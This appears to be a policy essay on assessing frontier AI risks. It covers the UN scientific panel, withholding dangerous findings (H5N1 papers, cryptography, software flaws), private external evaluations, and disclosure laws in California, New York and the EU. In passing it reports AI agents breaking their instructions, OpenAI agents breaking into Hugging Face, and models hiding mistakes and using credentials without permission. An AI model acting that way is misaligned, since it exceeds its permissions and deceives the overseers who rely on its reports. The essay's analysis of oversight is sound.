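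The first part of that warning has not come true, since the panel's critics complain that it says too much about catastrophic risk. The second part has more support. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against appointing the members. But an IPCC-style process would probably not have won US support, and a consensus rule would have let any government delay the report. On the IPCC's timetable, a panel created in August 2025 would also not finish its first assessment until between 2030 and 2032, by which time several generations of models would have been superseded.

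On balance the UN made the better choice, but the two bodies now do similar work and share evidence. The UN panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report when it says that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, so finding this claim in both reports does not amount to two independent findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned the UN against relying too much on the safety report.

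Governments discuss the UN panel's work at a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they still do not have to accept or reject any of it. If they had to answer the panel's main findings in writing by a deadline, as the US transportation secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations, the public would learn which findings they disputed, and the panel could still publish on time.

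### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should use the panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on minimum standards for frontier AI and on common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

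The timetable looks very optimistic. The Global Dialogue next meets in May 2027 and has no power to regulate. Guterres is also leaving office after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so a successor will have to do most of the negotiating. The industry is divided too. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX want development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta do not. It adds that in September several executives signed an agreement with President Trump that relies mainly on self-regulation.

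Even if countries agreed, the existing panel could not do what Guterres described. It may synthesise research on evaluation methods, which would help governments choose common ones. But it has no mandate to test a developer's model or inspect the records, so it cannot verify the developer's claims. It also cannot assess military AI, the first danger Guterres raised with the Security Council.

### When the key evidence is unpublished

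The launch of the preliminary report blurred the difference between reviewing evidence and verifying it. In a UN press release, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the realities the report describes "independently verified". The panel's members had independently reviewed the published evidence, but they had not checked the tests behind it. According to the report, developers design most safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share.

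Climate scientists have an easier task than AI panels because anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and many governments publish their own temperature records, whereas outsiders can't measure an unreleased AI model without its developer's permission. Pouget and colleagues noted that the first International AI Safety Report used only published sources and had no way to take in confidential data. Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the UN panel, which warns against relying on developers' assessments but uses evidence from developers and organisations close to them. For example, the research group Epoch AI built the FrontierMath test, but OpenAI paid for it and had access to many of the problems and solutions.

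The panel can still draw some conclusions safely. One well-documented case shows that something can happen, so the panel can say that agents have broken their instructions even if companies are hiding other cases. Public tests of released models give a rough minimum for what a developer's newest model can do, although a flawed or leaked test can make that figure too high. The panel can also check whether a company's published argument supports its conclusion.

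Claims about how often something happens, or that it never happens, are much weaker. The UN panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but that the size of the danger is poorly understood. Reviewing the literature more carefully may not help much if companies have not published the most informative trials.

Missing studies can badly mislead a panel. Suppose developers have run twelve trials of whether their models help novices with a dangerous task, and four found substantial help. The developers publish all eight reassuring trials but only one of the alarming ones. A panel that reads the nine published trials would find substantial help in 11% of them, when the figure across all twelve is 33%. It couldn't correct the error, because it wouldn't know that the other three trials existed.

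If developers had to register each trial before it began, the panel would know that three results were missing. It could then say that between one and four of the twelve trials, or 8% to 33%, had found substantial help. That range is wide, but it includes the true figure, and readers would know not to rely on the lower one. Medical researchers already register many drug trials in advance for this reason.

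Pouget and colleagues go further and suggest that trusted intermediaries collect companies' data and remove sensitive details before passing it to the panel. The government AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates. An intermediary could tell the panel how many of the three missing trials found substantial help, without identifying the companies or describing the task. The panel could then correct its estimate even if the trials were too dangerous to publish.

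## When to withhold a dangerous finding

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. But people also call a finding dangerous when publishing it would only embarrass them, help a competitor or give an opposing lawyer evidence. Outsiders who can't see the finding have trouble telling which reason is the real one.

### Information hazards and other reasons for secrecy

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The danger can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or from a general idea. For example, a capable country that knows a fission bomb is possible can work out the details for itself. Even drawing attention to public information can add to the danger, because an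 attacker has many methods to choose from and may not know which are promising.

Ideas are harder to cut from a paper than data, because cutting an idea usually means cutting the conclusion. Visible attempts to conceal something also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

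Bostrom's definition of an information hazard does not specify who must be harmed. His examples include a firm losing intellectual property to a rival and a criminal whose location the police might learn. Under this definition, a company can call almost any unwelcome disclosure an information hazard. For public risk assessment, the important question is whether publication would help someone injure other people.

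| Reason for secrecy | Who would suffer from publication | What usually deals with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Victims of an attack | Removing the details an attacker needs |
| Trade secrecy | The company, if rivals copy its methods | Showing the material to a regulator or a reviewer who isn't a rival |
| Legal exposure | The company, if injured people sue | Limits on how courts may use safety reports |
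| Embarrassment | The reputation of a company or agency | Nothing, because this is a bad reason for secrecy |

One test is to remove the details that would help an attacker and see whether the organization holding the finding still objects to publication. The Atomic Energy Commission would probably have failed this test in the 1960s, when it suppressed its new accident estimates partly because of how the public might react. NASA would have failed it in 2007, when it refused to release its survey of pilots. But the reasons for withholding can overlap. A description of a model's safeguards is useful both to competitors and to people who want to bypass those safeguards. A developer that removes such a passage can at least say which reason applies.

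### When secrecy saves lives

The case for withholding a finding has four premises:

1. The finding adds to what attackers already know.
2. Somebody would use it in an attack.
3. Defenders would gain less from publication than attackers would.
4. The secret will hold.

A rough calculation shows how they fit together. Let *a* be the chance that a capable group attempts an attack of the relevant kind in the next ten years, and *u* the amount by which the finding would raise that group's chance of success. Let *H* be the number of people a successful attack would kill, *s* the chance that the secret holds, and *B* the number of lives that defenders would save if they had the finding. Assume that a leak would reach attackers but not defenders. Withholding then saves more lives than publishing if

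*a* × *u* × *s* × *H* > *B*.

In an invented example, the chance of an attempt is 1%, the finding raises the chance of success by one percentage point, a successful attack would kill 10 million people, the finding has a 50% chance of staying secret if withheld, and publishing it would save 200 lives. Each later row of the table changes one of these numbers.

| Assumption | Lives saved by withholding | Lives saved by publishing | Better choice |
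|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 500 | 200 | Withhold |
| The finding raises the chance of success by only 0.1 points | 50 | 200 | Publish |
| The chance of an attempt is only 0.1% | 50 | 200 | Publish |
| Publication would save 2,000 lives | 500 | 2,000 | Publish |
| The secret has only a 10% chance of holding | 100 | 200 | Publish |

A tenfold change in any of the first three numbers has the same effect on the comparison, but some of the numbers are much more uncertain than others. Better secrecy could at most double the benefit of withholding here, because the secret already has a 50% chance of holding. But nobody knows within a factor of ten how likely an attempt is or how much a given paper would help an attacker. The help could be close to zero if the method is already in a textbook. Specialists can judge how much a paper would help by reading it, whereas evidence about attackers'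 intentions is scarce and mostly secret. The result usually depends on how much the finding adds to what attackers know, so reviewers should spend most of their time on that.

The case for withholding is also stronger when the possible disaster is larger. If the attack could kill a billion people, withholding would save 50,000 lives on the starting values, and publication would be the better choice only if at least three of the four changes in the table were made together. People who fear the worst disasters therefore tend to accept more secrecy.

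Giving the finding to trusted defenders can also reduce the harm from secrecy. If this preserves 80% of the benefit of publishing, withholding the finding from everyone else leads to 40 deaths rather than 200. Sharing makes a leak more likely, but in this example it is better than complete secrecy as long as the finding still has at least a 34% chance of staying secret.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

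H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed many of those known to have caught it. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes figures of 577 confirmed human infections and 340 deaths by January 2012. The virologist Peter Palese thought the true death rate was lower, because the count left out people with no symptoms. Others defended the high estimates.

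In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads in people. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them.

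In 2005, the board had supported open publication of research on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. This time it voted unanimously against full publication, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. "The worst-case scenarios here are just enormous," its chair, Paul Keim, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

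The government made the request public on 20 December 2011. Its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the recommendations as non-binding and promised secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need. The journals' editors agreed to consider the cuts only if there was a system for providing that access, and nobody had built one.

In January, 36 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they later extended. In February, the World Health Organization brought 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries to Geneva. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reported that the group thought publishing the full papers later would do more for public health than quickly publishing parts of them. The delay would give researchers time to explain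 the work and officials time to review its safety. Keim and Anthony Fauci, who ran the US government's infectious-disease institute, did not support the call for full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*.

The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publication of the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The board gave two main reasons (NSABB, 2012), both of which shifted the calculation above towards publication. The revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and new evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains.

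The public statement did not mention the failure to build a system for sharing the details. Ken Berns, a member of the board, was blunter in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that redaction could not work because there was no good international way to send the details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". The board had asked about the system at the March meeting and learned that officials were still looking for one. So the practical choice was between giving the details to everyone and withholding them from almost everyone, including health laboratories in the countries where the virus was spreading.

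*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. There is no public evidence that anyone has used either paper to make a weapon, but this only weakly supports the decision to publish, because such attempts are rare and the people who make them try to hide them. It is also hard to measure how much the papers have helped surveillance. The reversal was probably right given the choice the board faced, but a working system for giving vetted researchers access might have been better than either option.

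NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (November 2012) lists four features that could justify restricting a finding: the research makes a virus substantially more dangerous, the harm could come soon, medical countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and an attacker would need little more than the paper and readily available skills and materials. A study might justify restriction without all four. None of them concerns whether the finding would stay secret, although Fouchier had publicly described his H5N1 work three months before the board asked for cuts. According to the draft, there was still no way to share such findings only with people who needed them.

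### The Dutch export licence

The American vote did not settle whether Fouchier could publish, because the research had taken place in the Netherlands. Dutch officials said he needed an export permit to send the details outside the European Union, under rules meant to control the spread of weapons technology. Fouchier at first planned to publish without one. An official warned that this could mean up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Fouchier then applied, and the government granted the permit in April 2012.

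Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement itself in court. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that a district court ruled for the government in September 2013 and that an appeal court annulled the ruling in July 2015. The appeal judges found nothing to decide, since Fouchier had applied for and received a licence. They therefore left open whether a government may require a licence before scientists publish this kind of research.

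Requiring an export licence gives a government the legal power to block publication, which the American board lacked. But it is a clumsy way to control a finding, because the process starts only after the experiment is over and the paper is ready. It also covers only one country's researchers. If Kawaoka had published the same details in the United States, a Dutch refusal to grant a licence would have achieved little.

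The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2012) described another option for American lawmakers, in which the government would license researchers to do such experiments and see the results. Licensing would have created the missing group of vetted readers, but foreign scientists would have needed a way to join it.

### Cryptography

Governments had faced a similar problem with cryptography, the science of secret codes. In the 1970s American academics published new methods that let two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, worried that other countries would adopt codes it could not read. In 1977 one of its employees warned conference organisers that presenting such research might violate arms-export rules.

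In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group to look for a compromise. The group recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse to make. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented, arguing that even mild restraints would damage research that businesses needed to protect their data.

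A panel of the National Academy of Sciences then examined the wider fear that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired it. The Corson report, published in 1982 as *Scientific Communication and National Security*, concluded that the Soviet Union was obtaining a lot of technology but that very little of it came from universities or open research. The panel recommended leaving most research unrestricted and classifying the clearly dangerous part. It accepted limited controls on a small grey area if all of these conditions held:

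- The field was moving quickly from research to application.
- The research had direct military uses.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit soon.
- The United States was the only source, or other countries that had the knowledge guarded it equally well.

The last condition is that secrecy would work, which is not among the biosecurity board's four features. British government mathematicians, for example, invented the new kind of cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. Americans discovered it independently within a few years of the British invention, so the secrecy mostly kept British businesses from using it earlier.

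In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which set a simpler rule. Federally funded fundamental research would remain unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security required control, the government would have to classify it. The rule protected researchers from informal pressure, because officials had to either classify the research or leave it alone. But it left little room for partial restrictions. The biosecurity board faced this problem in 2012, when it described the available options as open publication or severe restriction, for example through classification.

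Open publication works better in cryptography than in research on dangerous viruses. When someone publishes a weakness in a code, its users can switch to another code, but people can't replace their immune systems. Codes that have survived years of public attack also deserve more trust than secret ones. But the public can't tell how much openness in cryptography has hampered intelligence gathering, because the NSA doesn't disclose which messages it failed to read.

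### Delayed disclosure of software flaws

Engineers can usually repair a software flaw, so the main question is when to publish the details. Under the common convention, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes the flaw 90 days after discovering it. If a repair is ready sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the repair, so that users have time to install it. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise leave a flaw unrepaired for years. In the calculation above, the repair reduces the finding's value to attackers almost to zero, at least for systems whose owners install it.

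AI has strained this arrangement. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their systems first. By late May Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Anthropic published totals and a few examples but withheld most of the details until repairs were in place.

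Repairs took much longer than finding the flaws. Anthropic (2026) reports the progress of its separate search of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

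Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a known repair. The share of real flaws repaired is somewhat higher, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review and some are probably false alarms. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs. But several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they could not keep up.

A longer delay would give maintainers more time to repair flaws, but also give attackers more time to find them. If attackers with a similar model have a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw each day, they have about a 9% chance of finding it within 90 days. If better models raise the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance rises to about 60%. So as strong models spread, the safest delay gets shorter, even though maintainers need longer to handle the growing number of reports. More people to write repairs would help, and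 Anthropic has begun to support an open-source foundation's work on this.

Confidentiality between the partners also had a drawback, because companies often share software components and a flaw that one partner finds may affect many others. The original agreements restricted what partners could disclose, but in May Anthropic told them they could share their findings publicly, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

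### Proving that a secret record exists

Anthropic lists flaws in open-source software using a method that would also suit dangerous AI tests. For each flaw, it publishes a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the full description. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to a detailed description, and even a tiny change to the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the description hasn't changed.

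The list had 7,349 entries in early November. At first an entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds its severity rating after telling the maintainers, and the software's name after the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list with a note, so Anthropic cannot quietly remove one. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. An outside body could fix this by keeping dated copies of the list.

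A developer could do the same with a trial of whether its model helps novices make a pathogen. It would publish a hash of the plan before the trial and a hash of the results afterwards. An international panel would then know that the trial existed, even if only a regulator could read the plan and results. If the result were a single word such as "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched, so the developer would have to add a long random string to the text before hashing it. The method also can't show that the results are true or that the developer has listed every trial, so a legal duty to register trials would still be necessary.

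### Reporting a dangerous test

STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests of AI models, shows how much a developer can publish without helping an attacker. It calls for a sample question from each test, but if the question is sensitive, the developer may black out the name of the pathogen and the steps of the procedure. In an illustrative sample by McCaslin and colleagues, readers can still see the structure of the task, the approximate length of the hidden passages and how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test. A biologist could judge from this whether the test requires real planning or only the recall of facts.

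Most of what developers leave out is not dangerous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a clear statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, though such a statement could hardly help anyone make a weapon.

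Such omissions can change how readers understand a result. In OpenAI's report on its model o3, both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59% on a virology test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI stated the format it used but did not warn that this version might be too easy to show progress. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the rest.

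A high score can be an attention hazard, because attackers who see it may decide the model is worth trying. But once the model is on sale, attackers can test it themselves, so withholding the score mainly keeps it from people who might demand better safeguards. SecureBio publishes such results. In April 2026 it spent a week testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, with the filters on biological content switched off. It reported that the model had beaten every human expert on its question-and-answer tests.

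When a developer withholds details that really are dangerous but includes an independent body's statement about them, the checklist gives the same credit as for publishing the details. This is reasonable, but a report could score well while readers learn very little. The statement would be more useful if the independent body listed what it had seen and said whether the withheld material supported the developer's conclusion.

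### Keeping secrets from each other

Developers and outside evaluators also keep information from each other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, which arises when each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

| | Wants to keep private | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
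| Developer | The model's internal numbers (its weights), training methods and data, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and protects secrets |
| Evaluator | Test questions, scoring methods | The exact version of the model, a copy without safeguards, sometimes its internal workings |

Evaluators have good reasons to hide their questions. Some questions contain dangerous information, and others lose their value if they end up in training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. A developer that knows the scoring method could also improve the score without making the model safer. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and cut pollution only during those tests.

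Evaluators usually send their questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Some developers promise not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. They suggest a neutral intermediary, new cryptographic methods, or special hardware.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a small trial of the hardware approach by Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute. The non-profit OpenMined put a model and a set of biology questions inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Both sides approved the test program in advance, and the enclave produced a certificate showing that it had run only that program. The test took less than two hours. In a real evaluation, the institute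 would have learned the results without seeing the model's weights, and Anthropic would not have seen the questions.

The trial is too limited to support Beers and Toner's conclusion that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. It used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a public set of questions as stand-ins for secret ones. Beers and Toner accept that testing the largest models this way would take significant engineering work. The trial also covered only questions and answers, whereas many current dangers come from agents that work for hours with other software. The developer could also still refuse to approve a test, which is why Beers and Toner want laws that require companies to cooperate with important research.

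One objection to hiding tests from developers is that their engineers know how to get the best out of a model. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Another objection is that other people can't correct a bad test if they can't see it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about tests in less sensitive fields. An evaluator could also keep the questions secret during the test, show the developer a sample afterwards, and then replace the questions in that sample.

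### Who gets access, and for how long

The bird-flu plan failed because nobody would run the system for sharing details. More organisations could run such a system for AI, including the government AI institutes and specialist groups like SecureBio. Whoever runs a system of tiered access still has to decide how many people to admit. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that it leaks is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. In the invented example at the start of this section, where the secret already had a 50% chance of getting out, sharing would be worse than complete secrecy once the group had more than 38 members. A small group could therefore see the full procedure for a dangerous experiment, while a larger group saw only the scores and edited transcripts.

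Somebody also has to choose the members. Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos Preview and, after consulting the US government and the security industry, announced in June that it would admit about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A company can set up such a programme quickly and has good reason to choose partners who will protect the model, but it has less reason to choose likely critics. A public body should therefore decide who sees withheld test results, or at least hear appeals from qualified researchers whom a developer has turned away.

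Secrecy should also end on a set date or when a set condition is met. Software flaws have a 90-day disclosure deadline, and the biosecurity board suggested in 2012 that scientists might delay a finding until countermeasures were widely available. An AI developer could promise to publish a withheld result once a vaccine existed, or once the same information was freely available elsewhere. An outside body would have to check periodically whether the condition had been met, since a developer with an embarrassing result would have little reason to do so.

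## What companies and governments disclose about AI testing

Until 2025, developers of frontier models mostly decided which test results to publish. California and the European Union have since required some disclosure, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Governments also test models, but differ greatly in how much they reveal. In December 2026, a British agency published a technical report on how two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network. The US government's rules for reviewing such models had by then been secret for four months.

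### Three disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report describing its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Their model reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that a company may put all of this in its system card. The law sets no standard for the summaries, so companies can leave out details such as the size of a trial.

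Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes these summaries confidential. Developers often use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them, so the public can't read about the most capable models until they are on sale.

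Companies may remove passages from the published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. Avoiding embarrassment or lawsuits is not a permitted reason, but no official approves redactions beforehand, and a company could cite cybersecurity to justify removing many awkward facts about its safeguards.

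New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the version she signed in March 2026 closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Those rules could in principle specify what a useful summary must contain.

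The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms. A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They may redact these documents only if a national-security law requires it. Each model report must include at least five random samples of the model's input and output from each relevant test, so officials can judge the test themselves.

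The European public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The public therefore gets more information under California's law, while the regulator gets more under the European code. Since the largest developers operate in both places, each set of rules partly covers what the other leaves out.

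| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with power to fine from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where necessary |
| What only the authority sees | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Much the same | Full framework, full model report and incident reports |
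| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Similar | Commercial sensitivity, protection of safeguards |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with a similar exception | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

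### Who hears about an incident

A California incident report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The attorney general or the emergency office may send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public can't obtain it through the state's public-records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Starting in 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary with anonymised totals.

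Totals would show whether incidents were becoming more common, but not why. California could also publish some of the reports without names, as NASA does in aviation. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might often guess which company had sent a report.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that occurs, loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a company's duty to report a similar event would depend mainly on whether the agents had deceived their developer. The statute also excludes deception that a test was designed to bring out. Aviation authorities collect thousands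 of reports of near misses, but a similar near miss in AI could easily fall outside all four categories.

Companies can disclose more than the law requires. The International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) describes a formal process that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 for investigating and publicly reporting model behaviour it considers unexpected or concerning. Disclosures like those in the headline are useful, but OpenAI decides which behaviour is concerning enough to report.

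Fines in California and New York are too small to matter much to the largest companies, but European fines could be large enough to change their decisions. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue finds that keeping a promise in its safety framework would delay a release by a month and cost it $100 million. A $1 million fine in California or New York wouldn't deter it from breaking the promise, even if the fine were certain. The European maximum would be $600 million, so a company that cared only about money would keep the promise if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above one in six. Bad publicity, lawsuits and fines for repeated violations are further deterrents in both Europe and the two states.

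Only public authorities can enforce New York's act. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that the act gives private citizens no right to sue. A researcher who notices that a model report leaves out a required result can complain to the attorney general but can't sue the developer under the act.

### How well the safety frameworks score

California can fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, so what they promise in those frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives a reason and quotes the relevant text for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check the judgments.

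Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
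| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and oversight | 20% | 75% |

The last column is the most useful part of the study because a company can't easily argue that a commitment is impractical if a competitor has already made it. The gap is largest for governance, where companies can copy methods from other industries. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Analysis has the lowest ceiling, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

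Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies define many of their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Most write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who would decide. Several measure their risk against what competitors are doing, so they could all lower their standards together without any one of them appearing to. Some weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification.

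California's law may discourage companies from making firmer commitments. A company that replaces "may consider pausing" with "will pause" gets a better score from the researchers, but it also gives the attorney general a promise to enforce. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, which gives cautious companies another reason to prefer the vaguer wording. The law would work better if it set minimum commitments, because companies couldn't then reduce their legal risk by promising less.

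A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. A company that promises to pause training when a test shows a dangerous ability, but then ignores the result, would score higher than one that says only that it may consider a pause, but does pause. The researchers accept that documents may not reflect practice, that their scores measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that scoring involves judgment. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a research group, during the study, and at least three had helped develop the risk-management scheme on which the criteria are based. A company with a sound but different approach would lose marks. The scores also predate the changes the companies have made in 2026.

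The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The highest grade in its December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its ranking, like the other study's, puts Anthropic first. Both studies depend largely on what companies choose to make public, so a company gets little credit for good practices it doesn't disclose and may escape criticism for bad ones it conceals.

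### The British cyber test of December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models and publishes many of the results, but it has no power to stop a release. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a summary of its hardest hacking test so far, and a full technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute did not deliberately leave a route for the model to find.

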